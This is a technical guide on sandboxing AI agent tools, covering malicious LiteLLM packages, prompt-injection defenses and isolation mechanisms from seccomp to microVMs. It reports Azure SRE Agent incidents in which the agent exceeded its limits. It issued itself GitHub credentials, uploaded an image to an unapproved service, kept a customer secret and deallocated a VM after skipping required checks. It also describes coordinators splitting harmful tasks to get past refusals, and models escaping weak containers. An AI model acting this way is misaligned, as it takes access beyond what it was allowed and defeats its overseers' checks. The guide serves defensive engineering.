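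Fourteen cases are too few for a precise rate, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Even in a random sample, zero out of 14 would be consistent with a true rate as high as 19%, and this sample wasn't random. The manual check of all 1,555 skills is much stronger evidence for the same conclusion. In the 36 skills with both a dangerous flaw in their own code and a known flaw in a dependency, the researchers found no way for an attacker to use the first to reach the second.

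The case for narrowing dependencies as a defense against known flaws is therefore weak. If a developer removes ten packages with known flaws from a typical skill, agent input probably couldn't have reached any of those flaws anyway. The developer's time would be better spent on the skill's own code, where the study confirmed exploitable flaws in 315 skills. In a separate experiment with a live agent, most injected commands ran in the agent's own shell before the skill started.

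Removing unused packages makes the remaining warnings easier to handle. If a developer has 100 warnings and knows that most concern code that never runs, they are likely to ignore all the warnings, including the few that matter.

The 3.0% is an average over many kinds of skill, and some tools will be worse. A PDF extractor passes an outsider's file directly to a large parser, so a flaw in that parser is much more likely to be reachable. One of the three most common reachable flaws in the study was an infinite loop in PyPDF2, a library for reading PDFs. A supplier could exploit a flaw like that by sending a contract that makes the document assistant hang. For the extractor, updating and isolating the parser matter more than the average suggests.

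### LiteLLM and malicious packages

The ClawHub study excluded malicious packages, and the reachability argument doesn't apply to them because they need no input from the agent. LiteLLM escaped the attack through `mistralai` but was itself hit by two malicious-package compromises in 2026.

On March 24, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. PyPI traces the attack to a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran as part of their release process. The compromise exposed the token for publishing LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched for environment variables, login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, then encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

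The compromise reached agent software almost immediately. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company discovered it after an MCP plugin inside Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, brought in LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. The malware started a new Python process, which triggered the malware again, and the growing number of processes crashed the machine. Without this bug in the malware, the theft might have gone unnoticed for longer.

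FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* (2026) counts 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM at the time and classifies 88% of them as exposed. The analysis covers only direct dependents, so the full number was higher. Programs downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times.

The versions were available for about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM, 46 minutes according to FutureSearch, and two hours and 32 minutes according to PyPI. PyPI's figure fits the number of downloads better, because PyPI estimates about 1,700 LiteLLM installations a minute in normal times, which would make only about 78,000 in 46 minutes.

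The second attack came on October 21. LiteLLM (2026) reports that this time the project's own release pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version. A user who checked the signature would have found it valid. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) adds that the malware also looked for the login files of coding agents, including Codex and Claude.

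A lock file helps with both attacks because it keeps the installer on the older version. The March attack didn't affect LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the program and its packages, because its builders had fixed the versions of its dependencies. In October the attacker's build replaced the images named "latest" and "main-stable" for about two and a half hours. Anyone who downloaded an image by either name during that time got the malware, so a deployment should identify an image by its hash.

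For updates, PyPI recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore versions released within a set period, such as the last three days. All the malicious Python releases described here disappeared from PyPI within a few hours, so a three-day cooldown would have avoided them. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises developers to scan for known flaws and make exceptions when needed. It works only if someone else notices the malware before the cooldown ends, so malware that is harder to detect could still get through.

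If one of the document assistant's tools had included LiteLLM without needing it, narrowing that tool's dependencies would have removed LiteLLM and prevented the attack on that tool. If a tool did need LiteLLM, isolation would have limited the theft to what that tool could read. The stolen data would still have included the model provider's key, since LiteLLM can't work without one.

The worst place for such a package is the harness, which calls the model and fetches credentials for the tools. The count of pairs above does not include the harness's own packages. Splitting the tools does not protect the harness from a malicious library of its own, so the developer should keep the harness's dependency list as short as possible.

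### Why the package has to be absent

Some developers try to narrow a tool's dependencies without uninstalling anything. One method is the lazy import, where the program loads a package only when it reaches a function that needs it. Another is the optional extra, a group of packages that the installer adds only on request, as when simple-salesforce requires the cryptographic features of pyjwt.

The two malicious versions of LiteLLM from March show the limits of lazy imports. In version 1.82.7, the hostile code was in LiteLLM's server component and ran only if a program loaded that component. A lazy import could have kept the code from running as long as nobody used the function that triggered the import. Version 1.82.8 added a `.pth` file, a type of file that can contain code and that Python processes every time it starts. FutureSearch notes that the malware could therefore run during installation.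 A program that never imported LiteLLM would still have run it. The October version also used Python's start-up files.

Lazy imports have the same weakness against an attacker who exploits a flaw elsewhere, because hostile code running in the process can import any package in the environment.

An optional extra is better, because the package is installed only if the extra is requested. But a single request makes the package available to every tool in the environment. If the PDF extractor and the mail sender share an environment, and the extractor requires an extra with 20 packages, the mail sender can load all 20 too. A dependency deep in the graph can also require an extra without the developer noticing. The developer should check the list of packages in the finished environment, since the tool's own configuration file shows only the dependencies its author declared.

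## Deciding which operations run together

Once each tool has only the packages it needs, the developer has to decide which tools can share a compartment. If two tools share one, each gains the other's permissions. There are five common ways to place the boundaries.

| Placement | What a compromised tool can still reach | What state survives | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agent in one compartment | The harness, every other tool and all their credentials | Everything, until the compartment fails | Prototypes, one person's own assistant |
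| Harness outside, model-written code and tools inside | The files, network access and credentials of everything else inside | The conversation, plus workspace files if the harness keeps them | Hosted agents that write and run code |
| One compartment per MCP server | Every tool and credential on the same server | The server's memory and files while it runs | Servers from other developers |
| One compartment per tool | That tool's permissions and data from its earlier calls | That tool's own files | Tools with different dangerous permissions |
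| A fresh compartment per call | The input and permissions of that call | Only what the harness saves | Parsing strangers' files |

Developers can combine these placements. For example, a harness outside the boundary can keep one compartment running for the code runner and start a fresh one for each PDF.

### The whole agent in one compartment

Managed Agents is Anthropic's hosted service for running long tasks with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the harness, the session log and the code Claude wrote originally shared one container, which is a group of processes with its own view of files, network and users. This was simple to build because Claude could edit files directly and the developers didn't have to design interfaces.

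The drawback was that Claude's code ran next to the service's credentials. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment variables, and an attacker could then use the credentials to start new, unrestricted sessions. If the container failed, the session was lost too.

Isolating the whole agent protects the rest of the computer, which may be what someone with a personal assistant needs most. Octopus Deploy, a company that makes software for releasing applications, recommends isolating local agents, which one person sets up with their own credentials and various tools. For shared agents, which do a specific job for many users, it recommends separating the harness from the tools.

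Some coding agents put a boundary around only the tool that runs shell commands. Scott Logic, a software consultancy, points out that this leaves the agent's MCP servers outside, whereas a boundary around the whole agent covers every program it starts. The default settings also need checking, because Scott Logic found that they let the sandboxed shell in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read the entire computer and receive the user's environment variables.

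### Moving the harness out

Anthropic later moved the harness out of the container and stored the session log separately from both. The harness now calls the container like any other tool. If the container fails, Claude receives an error message and can try again in a new container. If the harness fails, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. The tokens stay outside the container, so the code Claude writes can't read them.

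OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends the same split and describes running the harness inside the compartment as convenient for prototypes. It distinguishes three kinds of saved state: the harness's record of the conversation and approvals, the details needed to reconnect to an existing compartment, and a snapshot of the workspace files. The snapshot needs the most caution after an attack, because restoring it in a new compartment also restores any hostile program that a compromised tool left in the workspace.

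Moving the harness out does not separate the tools from one another. If the document assistant's four tools stay in one compartment, all 75 of their packages can still use the mail token.

### The Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems. In its first design, the harness, the tools, the credentials and the model's code all ran on one machine. Microsoft describes four incidents, none involving an attacker, that led it to change this design.

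- **A self-issued credential.** In an early test, the agent's short-lived token for GitHub, a site for hosting code, expired. The agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens to its own files.
- **An image sent to a stranger.** The agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for viewing images. It found a free text-recognition service on the public internet and uploaded the picture. This was a test image, but it could have been a customer's.
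- **A memorised secret.** The agent came across a credential in a customer's code and repeated it in its report. It also stored the credential in its long-term memory, next to a reminder not to use it.
- **A wrongly deallocated machine.** The agent was supposed to make five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine, which shuts it down and releases its hardware. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent decided that the case resembled an earlier one where deallocation had been safe, and went ahead.

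Microsoft then split the system in two. The harness stayed in a trusted environment, while the tools and the model's code moved into a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Each agent has its own microVM, which communicates with the harness through a narrow interface and can contact only approved network destinations. Microsoft concluded that better checks on the original machine would not have been enough, because the code they were meant to control could have modified or stopped them.

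This move would have stopped one of the four incidents, made one harder and left two unaffected. Its network rule would have stopped the image upload, because a free text-recognition site would not be an approved destination. A microVM with open internet access would have allowed the upload.

The self-issued credential would have been harder to get, because the agent could no longer have read the login procedure in the harness's source code. But GitHub's login procedure is public, so a capable model might have written the code without help, and the agent still needs to reach GitHub for its work. Microsoft says a proxy outside the microVM now closes this gap by adding credentials to outgoing requests, so the agent never holds them.

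Isolation would not have stopped the agent from memorising the secret, because its job included reading the customer's code and the credential came back to the model as ordinary text. Microsoft's *Security Overview* lists the agent's memory as persisting across sessions, so starting a fresh microVM would not erase the secret. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model receives them.

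The move also wouldn't have prevented the wrong deallocation, because the agent had permission to deallocate the machine and used a valid route. Microsoft now requires a person to approve every change to a production system, and it blocks deletions entirely. It is also building a separate guard that rates each action by what it does, what it affects and the strength of the evidence for it, so low-risk changes can proceed without approval.

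The redesigned agent still has one compartment for many tools. According to the *Security Overview*, the Python and terminal tools share a session throughout a conversation, with more than 700 packages installed. A malicious package among them could alter a file that a later call relies on. It could not alter files in other conversations, which have separate sessions, and there would be no stored credentials for it to steal.

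Microsoft also found that the agent could perform an action blocked in one tool by using another route that skipped the check. A developer should therefore search the inventory for every tool that can produce the same effect.

### One compartment per server or per tool

Isolating each MCP server is often the easiest improvement, because many servers already run as separate processes. *Agent Sandboxing*, an online guide, describes isolating MCP servers as the main use of Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which restricts a process's file and network access. Arjun Sambamoorthy of Cisco, quoted by Octopus Deploy, also recommends isolating servers from each other.

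How much this helps depends on how the server's developer bundled the tools. If the PDF extractor and the mail sender share a server, up to 50 packages could use the mail token instead of ten.

Giving each tool its own compartment keeps it from inheriting access that only another tool needs. Suppose the document assistant's web fetcher and code runner share a container. The fetcher needs network access, so any shell command the code runner starts has it too. The code runner doesn't need the network to add up amounts, but a misled model could now use the code runner to upload the contracts. As Scott Logic notes, a harness check that blocks commands before they start doesn't restrict what a program does once it is running, and an agent that can write its own code can get around the check.

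Sandlock is a Linux program that gives each command its own permissions and needs no administrator rights (Wang and Zheng, 2026). The developer specifies which files a command can read or change, which network destinations it can contact and how many processes it can start. The kernel enforces the rules fixed in advance, and a supervising process handles decisions that depend on what the command is doing.

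The supervisor can also remove permissions while the work is in progress. For example, installing packages needs the network, but the tests that follow usually don't. The harness can cut off network access when the test program starts.

Sandlock can also pass data through a chain of commands with different permissions. In one of Wang and Zheng's examples, the first command reads a private file and passes the contents to a second, which converts them to capital letters. The second command has no access to the private folder, so an attacker who took it over would get the text it received but could not open any other file there.

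Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of Sandlock's rules, and all ten gave the right result. In one, a stage of a chain tried to read a folder that only another stage had permission to use, and Sandlock blocked it. The checks show that the rules work in simple cases, but none involved a skilled attacker trying to break out. Sandlock's processes also share the host's kernel, and its developers recommend a microVM when hostile users share a machine.

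They also point out that Sandlock limits what a command can do but not what it passes on. A compromised PDF extractor could still return false amounts or hidden instructions. Sandlock cannot check whether the developer has divided the work sensibly, either. If the developer gives the code runner network access by mistake, Sandlock will allow it.

### A fresh compartment for each call

A compartment that stays open between calls can carry an attack from one call to the next. If a hostile contract takes over the PDF parser, the parser could change the text of every contract it reads afterwards. A fresh compartment for each contract prevents this, provided the harness gives it access to only that contract. If every new compartment can read the whole folder, the hostile contract can still reach the others.

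Starting so many compartments is practical with a light sandbox. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup time on its developers' workstation. Tools that need to keep state between calls are harder to isolate. The code runner may write a script in one call and run it in the next, which would fail if each call started with a fresh workspace.

Sandlock records a command's file changes separately from the original files. The harness can then apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. Discarding them does not undo effects outside the files, such as a web request the command has already made.

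### Tool results meet again in the model's context

None of the five placements by itself keeps the tools' results apart, because the results normally all go into the same model context, the text the model receives as input. A web page can therefore influence an email even if the fetcher and the mail sender run on different computers.

In their May 2026 comparison of agents with operating systems, Pirch and colleagues looked for an equivalent of the separation between processes. When a Linux script runs several programs, the programs cannot read each other's memory and can exchange data only through explicit channels, such as files. None of the four agents in the comparison had a similar separation for the model's context. An agent sometimes drops old tool results when it summarises a long conversation, but none of the four did this as a security measure.

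All four agents also let an attacker obtain data from another user's session and sent messages to people they should not have contacted. When the researchers repeated the tests on one agent, IronClaw, with GPT-5.5 as its model, the attempt to obtain another user's data failed within their budget. Changing the model can therefore change the result, but a developer can't rely on the choice of model as a boundary between users.

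A hostile instruction that arrives early has more chances to work because it stays in the message list. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with no defenses on tasks with four rounds of tool use. Attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time if the hostile text arrived in the first round, 15.38% in the second, 5.88% in the third and never in the fourth. Some of this drop is probably just because an agent that has nearly finished has few steps left for an attacker to redirect.

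### Giving tools separate contexts

Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call its own context, with only the data it needs and explicit channels for input and output. AgentSys is similar: its main agent starts a worker, a separate conversation with a model, for each tool call. The worker reads the raw result and returns only the values the main agent asked for, and ordinary program code checks their format. The worker's conversation never enters the main agent's context.

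With this separation alone, attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time. AgentSys can also check tool calls and clean suspicious text. With both features on, attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, and 4.25% of the time on another set, ASB. The full system completed 64.36% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.54% for an undefended agent, so the protection didn't make it less useful in these tests. Wen and colleagues report that the system also remained effective against attackers who adapted to the defense.

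A simpler design uses two agents with different tools. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) had one agent read emails and write summaries. A second agent received only the summaries and could send email. They tested this design on 649 prompt injections that had succeeded against a single agent that could both read and send email.

| Design | Successful attacks, out of 649 |
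|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 |
| Single agent, summary in fixed fields | 92 |
| Two agents | 2 |
| Two agents, summary in fixed fields | 0 |

The split clearly accounts for most of the drop in successful attacks, but its benefit is smaller than the table suggests. The single agent's score is 100% because the researchers selected attacks that had already succeeded against it. Models vary from run to run, so some of the 649 attacks would probably have failed against the same agent on a second try.

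The attackers had also written their messages for a single agent, and Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks designed to survive the summary. In the full design, 63.7% of summaries still contained injected content. The second agent ignored it in these tests, but an attacker who knew about that agent could write instructions for it. Cheng and Tsao claim that the defense works no matter how convincing an injection is. That is true of the reader, which has no tool for sending email, but the second agent has one and still acts on text an attacker has influenced.

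Using several agents also creates new channels between them. Jing and colleagues describe studies in which one compromised agent passed hostile instructions to others in ordinary messages. Fixed message formats reduce this risk most when the fields are narrow. For example, a field that accepts only a number can't contain an instruction to forward a folder, though the number may still be wrong.

Separate contexts also hide information that might have revealed a problem. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) describes a system where a coordinating agent calls specialists, each with a fresh context. A specialist receives the original task or the other specialists' results only if the coordinator includes them. In the study's tests, coordinators broke harmful tasks into narrow instructions that left out the harmful goal. A specialist that would refuse the full task may therefore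 carry out its part.

### Grouping the document assistant's tools

The document assistant's harness should run outside all the tool compartments, and each of the four tools should have its own.

| Tool | How long its compartment lasts | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| PDF extractor | One contract | That contract, read only |
| Code runner | One task | A workspace and the programs in it |
| Web fetcher | One call | The network |
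| Mail sender | As long as the assistant runs | The mail token and the mail service |

The PDF extractor gets a fresh compartment each time because suppliers control its input and parsers often have flaws. The code runner keeps its workspace until the task ends so that the model can build on earlier results. The web fetcher needs no state from earlier requests, so using a fresh compartment each time has little downside. Restarting the mail sender for each message would help less, because every new copy would still need the token.

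If four compartments are too many to maintain, the best pair to combine is the PDF extractor and the code runner. This raises the number of package-permission pairs from 135 to at most 245, but none of the added pairs involves the network or the mail token. The main new risk is that a compromised parser could alter the calculations. Combining the web fetcher and the mail sender, which both use the network, would put the mail token in the same compartment as code that handles strangers' web pages.

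The contexts should be divided similarly. One worker should read the contracts and return only the supplier's number, the currency and the amount. Another should read the web page and return only the exchange rate. A single worker with both tools would be risky, because instructions in a hostile contract could make it put contract text into a web address. The main agent then receives the checked values and uses the code runner to calculate the total and the mail sender to send it.

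With this arrangement, the line of white text in the contract reaches only a worker that cannot send email. That worker might still return the wrong amount, so the user should compare large totals with the contracts. The protection is also weaker if the user asks for a summary of each contract's terms, because the worker then has to return free text, and the supplier's words can influence the main agent again.

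## How processes, containers and virtual machines confine a tool

Each of the document assistant's four compartments needs a boundary that stops the code inside from exceeding its permissions. The boundary can be anything from a user account to a virtual machine. The options differ mainly in what checks the code's requests and how much the compartment shares with the host, the computer it runs on.

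Suppose a supplier's contract has exploited a flaw in the PDF parser, so the supplier's code is now running inside the extractor. The code tries to read the user's private login key, a file in the user's home folder, and to connect to a server that the supplier controls. The extractor never needs to do either of these things.

| Boundary | What checks the requests | What the tool shares with the host | A failure that defeats it |
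|---|---|---|---|
| Process, same user | The kernel, by user | User account, files, network, kernel | None needed |
| Process, different user | The kernel, by user | Files open to all users, network, kernel | A private file with loose permissions |
| System-call filter (seccomp) | The kernel, by type of request | Whatever the filter allows, kernel | A dangerous call that the filter leaves out |
| Path rules (Landlock, macOS sandbox) | The kernel, by folder | Allowed folders, kernel | A rule that covers too much |
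| Container | The kernel, within the container's own view | Shared folders, kernel | A kernel flaw |
| Kernel in user space (gVisor) | gVisor | Shared folders, a small part of the kernel | A flaw in gVisor together with one in the kernel |
| MicroVM | Its own kernel, then its virtual devices | Shared folders, processor, the software that runs the microVM | A flaw in that software |
| WebAssembly | The WebAssembly runtime | The process it runs in | A flaw in the runtime |

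A flaw in the host's kernel can defeat any of the first five, however carefully the developer has set them up.

### A separate process

Ordinary code can't operate the disk or the network card directly, because the processor reserves that for the kernel. To open the login key, the supplier's code makes an `openat` system call with the file's path. The kernel compares the file's owner and permission settings with the user identity of the process. If they allow access, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a number the process uses to read the file. To reach the server, the code calls `socket` to create an endpoint and `connect` to link it to the server's address. The kernel doesn't normally check whether the user is allowed to connect to that address.

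If the harness starts the extractor as a separate process under the user's account, both requests succeed. The kernel opens the key because the key and the process belong to the same user. ilSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* describes the same behavior on Windows, where programs, including any PowerShell or Python process that an agent starts, inherit the permissions of the account that started them.

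The separate process has its own memory, so the harness keeps running if a malformed contract crashes the parser. This separation does little for security, however. Linux usually lets a process read the environment variables that another process of the same user started with. If the harness received the mail token in an environment variable, the supplier's code can read it without accessing the harness's memory.

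Running the extractor under a different user, as OpenSSH did with its child process, makes the first request fail if, as usual, only the key's owner can read it. The connection still succeeds unless the developer adds a firewall rule for that user. The extractor can also still read any file that is open to all accounts, which includes much of the system's configuration and sometimes other people's project folders, so the boundary fails if even one of those files contains a secret.

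### System-call filters and path rules

Seccomp, a Linux feature, restricts which system calls a process can make. The process, or the program that starts it, gives the kernel a small filter. The kernel runs the filter before every system call and, depending on the result, carries out the call, returns an error or stops the process. Programs that the process starts inherit the filter and cannot remove it.

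A seccomp filter can stop both of the supplier's requests, but only by blocking whole kinds of operation. The filter receives the system call's number and raw arguments. In `openat`, the file argument is the memory address where the path is stored, and the filter can't read the path itself. It can therefore block all file opening, but it can't allow the contract and refuse the login key. `connect` passes the server's address in the same way, so the filter can't tell one server from another. It can refuse all internet connections, because the type of connection is a plain number in the `socket` call.

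For the PDF extractor, this bluntness can be acceptable. The harness opens the contract and starts the parser with that file already open. Once the parser has loaded its libraries, it applies a filter that blocks it from opening more files or creating internet connections. The filter breaks any parser that needs to load fonts from disk while processing a document.

The usual weakness is an incomplete filter. Linux often has more than one system call for the same job, so a filter that blocks `openat` but not the newer `openat2` still lets the tool open files. A safer filter allows only the calls the tool needs.

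Landlock, which has been part of Linux since 2021, can distinguish between files, which seccomp can't. A process lists the folders it needs and what it may do in each, then applies the list to itself. Outside those folders, the kernel then refuses any operation the rules cover. It checks the file that a path actually leads to, so an attacker can't use a link in the contracts folder to reach the login key. As with seccomp, the process can add restrictions later but can't remove any.

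Landlock's network rules are coarser. Those added in Linux 6.7 restrict connections over TCP, the protocol behind most web and mail traffic, by port number. A rule that lets the web fetcher use port 443, the standard port for secure web pages, also lets it contact the supplier's server on that port. These rules don't restrict other protocols, so a developer who wants the extractor to have no network access should also use seccomp to block internet connections.

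Neither seccomp nor Landlock closes files that are already open. If the harness starts the extractor without closing the mail log, the supplier's code may be able to read the log through the inherited descriptor. Many programs use whatever Landlock features the kernel supports and carry on without the rest, so the same tool may run with fewer restrictions on an old kernel and show no error.

The macOS sandbox, also known as Seatbelt, combines both kinds of control. The developer writes a profile that allows or denies operations such as reading files under a certain folder, and the kernel checks each operation against it. A profile can treat outgoing connections to the local computer differently from all others, but it can't name a particular website. Coding agents therefore tend to allow connections only to a proxy on the same computer, a program that forwards approved requests. Apple has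 deprecated the command that starts programs under such a profile, but Anthropic's Claude Code and other agents still rely on the sandbox.

Developers can apply these controls without rewriting the agent. InfoQ (2026) describes Guardian Shell, a project that starts each agent in a separate group of processes and enforces each agent's own policy with Landlock, seccomp and small monitoring programs in the kernel.

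### Containers and the shared kernel

A container changes what the supplier's code can find, mainly through namespaces, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own version of a system resource. The container has its own file tree. Unless someone has shared the user's home folder with the container, the login key isn't in that tree, and `openat` returns an error because the file doesn't exist.

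A network namespace similarly has its own network interfaces and routing table. If no interface leads outside, `connect` fails because the code has no way to reach the server. But Docker, the best-known container software, normally gives a new container a virtual interface with access to the internet. With those defaults, the supplier's code can't read the login key but can upload the contract. The developer has to turn the network off explicitly.

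A typical container also uses control groups, which limit its memory, processor time and number of processes. These limits wouldn't stop either of the supplier's requests, but they would have helped against the malicious LiteLLM version from March, which crashed a machine by starting more and more processes. Container software also removes most of the superuser's special privileges, such as the ability to load code into the kernel, so an attacker who becomes the superuser inside the container has much less power than the host's superuser.

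Bubblewrap is a small Linux program that sets up namespaces for a single command, so a coding agent can use it without building a full container. Claude Code uses Bubblewrap on Linux. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a page of notes on Microsoft's agent sandbox, summarizes Bubblewrap as namespaces plus seccomp.

The main argument against relying on containers is that all containers on a machine send their system calls to the same kernel. That kernel enforces user identities, seccomp filters, Landlock rules and namespaces. If the supplier's code can exploit a kernel flaw, it can run with the kernel's rights, and these controls no longer restrict it. Combining several controls reduces the number of flaws the code can reach, but one reachable flaw can still be enough to bypass them all.

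An attacker inside a container has many places to look for such a flaw. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and Docker's default filter blocks about 44 of them, according to its documentation. The rest lead into a very large body of code, most of it written in C, where small memory errors can let an attacker take control.

Fedora Magazine cites recent Linux kernel flaws that let an ordinary user become the superuser as a sign that containers are not enough as a security boundary. That conclusion is sound for code that someone might have written to attack the kernel, but some of the flaws need a system call that a good filter blocks or a privilege that the container has dropped, so they don't work from inside every container.

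For one person's document assistant, a careless setting is more likely to cause trouble than a new kernel flaw. A developer may share the whole home folder with the container, run it in a mode that keeps the superuser's privileges, or let it control the host's container software. In tests, AI models have escaped from weakly configured containers. Similarly, Microsoft doesn't consider a Windows container's boundary robust if the design lets a process with administrator rights inside the container interact with the host.

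Stronger isolation is more worthwhile when programs from unrelated users share a machine. Azure App Service, a Microsoft service that hosts many customers' applications on shared machines, uses Hyper-V, Microsoft's virtual machine software, to isolate each Windows container. Martinez (2020), in *Security for Windows containers using Hyper-V Isolation*, explains that this effectively gives each container its own kernel, whereas containers under ordinary process isolation share one.

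### A kernel in user space

gVisor, which Google released in 2018, reduces the tool's contact with the host's kernel by putting a second kernel in between. This second kernel is an ordinary program, written in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory mistakes common in C. The tool's developer doesn't have to change any code.

When the supplier's code calls `openat`, gVisor intercepts the call and looks for the path among the container's files. The login key isn't there, so gVisor returns an error. When the extractor opens the contract, gVisor gets access to that one file from the host. For the connection, gVisor builds the packets with its own network code and sends them through the container's interface. The connection fails if the container has no interface, but it succeeds with the usual one because gVisor changes which code handles the request without changing what is permitted.

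gVisor still needs the host's kernel for basic work such as getting memory, but it uses a much smaller set of system calls and runs under a seccomp filter of its own. An attacker who finds a flaw in gVisor therefore gains control of a restricted program. To take over the host, they would normally need a second flaw in the part of the kernel that gVisor can still reach.

The tutorial site Adam the Automator presents gVisor and microVMs as the two alternatives to standard containers for AI agents on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The choice often depends on whether the machine's processor supports virtualization. A microVM needs that support, which many rented cloud machines don't offer, while gVisor can run without it. But gVisor has to imitate Linux, and does so incompletely, so some tools run slowly or fail.

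### MicroVMs

A microVM runs its own complete kernel, usually Linux. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, uses the processor to keep the microVM's memory separate from the host's. Another program, the monitor, emulates the few devices the microVM needs, such as a disk and a network card.

When the supplier's code tries to read the login key, the microVM's kernel searches its virtual disk, which is typically a single file on the host and doesn't contain the key. Even if the code exploits a flaw in that kernel and becomes the superuser, it still finds only the contents of the virtual disk. If the code ran in a container, the same flaw could expose the whole host.

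When a tool in a microVM tries to open a network connection, the microVM's kernel builds the packets and passes them to the virtual network card. The virtual machine monitor hands them to the host, where firewall rules allow or block them. If the microVM has no network card, the packets can't leave it.

To escape a virtual machine, an attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the monitor or the processor. Amazon runs customers' short programs next to one another using a monitor called Firecracker, which it designed to make flaws in the monitor less likely. Firecracker emulates only a few devices, so it has less code to attack than a monitor for a full virtual machine. Amazon also supplies a helper program that confines Firecracker with namespaces, control groups and an unprivileged user, and Firecracker applies its own system-call filter. An attacker who takes over the monitor is then roughly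 as confined as one inside a strict container.

libkrun makes a microVM convenient for someone who already uses containers. Fedora Magazine shows how to use it with podman, a program similar to Docker. The user adds one option to the usual command, and the container starts as a microVM, typically within hundreds of milliseconds. The microVM ignores the container's setting for which user to run as and starts as the superuser, so the article adds a script that switches to an ordinary user before starting Claude Code.

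In this setup, the microVM shares the project folder with the host, and a separate storage area keeps Claude's login details and settings between sessions. Code inside the microVM can change the project and read those login details without escaping. The boundary therefore protects the shared folder much less than it protects the rest of the host.

libkrun also depends on the host more than the words "virtual machine" suggest. Its monitor can open shared files and make network connections for the microVM. The project's description of its security model, to which Fedora Magazine refers readers, therefore treats the microVM and the monitor as a single unit. Whatever the monitor can reach on the host, an attacker inside might reach through it, so the container restrictions around the monitor still matter.

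Fedora Magazine warns that a microVM does not provide perfect isolation and recommends running dangerous software in a full virtual machine or one in the cloud. The cloud machine is clearly safer for the user's own computer because the user's files aren't on it. A full virtual machine on the same computer is less obviously an improvement, because it usually emulates more devices than a microVM, and each of them could contain a flaw. It would help mainly if it shared no folders with the host.

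### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that browsers and other software can run. A WebAssembly program, or module, has no instruction for making a system call. It can use only its own memory and the functions that the surrounding software gives it when it starts. The program that runs the module, called the runtime, prevents the module from reading or writing outside that memory.

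Suppose the developer compiles the PDF parser to WebAssembly. The harness copies the contract into the module's memory, starts the module and copies the text out. The module has no function for opening files or connecting to a server, so the supplier's code can't make either kind of request and there are none to check.

If a tool must open files itself, the developer can use WASI, a standard set of functions for tasks like this. The runtime gives the module a handle to one folder. To open a file, the module passes that handle and a path inside the folder, and the runtime rejects any path that leads out of the folder. Without a handle to the home folder, the module can't refer to the login key.

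The arrangement's safety depends on the functions the developer provides. If one of them runs any command it receives, the module can do whatever that command can do. The runtime is the other weak point. It often runs inside the harness's own process, so a flaw in it could give the supplier's code every permission the harness has. Putting the runtime in a separate, restricted process removes most of that risk.

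WebAssembly also doesn't fix the parser's bugs, so the supplier can still exploit one to overwrite the module's own memory and change the text it returns. Firefox uses WebAssembly to confine several of its parsing libraries, with a toolkit called RLBox that makes the browser check what they return. The biggest practical obstacle is that many libraries, especially Python packages partly written in other languages, need extra work before they can run as WebAssembly.

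### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) lets a developer describe a tool's permissions once and choose among several of these boundaries. The developer writes a configuration file listing the files and network destinations a program needs, and MXC translates the list into the controls of the chosen boundary. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the company's release announcement, explains that the program can't control the policy, so an agent can't grant itself more access. The developer can confine a single tool, the harness, or the whole agent.

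MXC has four types of container.

| Type | How it confines a program | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Process | AppContainer, Bubblewrap or the macOS sandbox | Windows, Linux, macOS |
| Session | A separate Windows account and desktop | Windows |
| WSL | A Linux container | Windows |
| MicroVM (experimental) | A separate kernel, with hardware support | Set by the experimental release |

AppContainer is the Windows mechanism for confining a process. Normally, a process can open the login key if its user may read it. A process in an AppContainer can open the key only if the file's access list also includes the container or a group the container belongs to. It can't connect to the supplier's server unless the container has permission to use the network.

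The session type suits agents that operate programs through their windows. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) explains that a separate session keeps the agent away from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. For example, the agent can't read a password that the user has just copied.

The WSL type relies on the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows. According to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft gibt WSL Containers für Windows frei*, network traffic from these containers passes through processes that belong to the Windows user. Microsoft wants the containers to work with company firewalls and private networks. A tool in such a container may therefore be able to reach the company's internal sites whenever the user can, so the developer should check the network rules rather than assume that a Linux container has a separate network.

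Microsoft announced an early preview of MXC on June 2, 2026, and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent was already using it, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue*. The preview's documentation warned that nobody should treat any MXC configuration as a security boundary yet. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* adds that the documentation described the default policies as too permissive, and that the network proxy on Linux and macOS was cooperative.

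In a cooperative arrangement, the sandbox provides a setting that directs the program's traffic through the proxy. Well-behaved software follows the setting, but the supplier's code would bypass the proxy by calling `connect` with the server's address. With an enforced proxy, the sandbox closes every other route, for instance by giving the tool a network namespace that leads only to the proxy.

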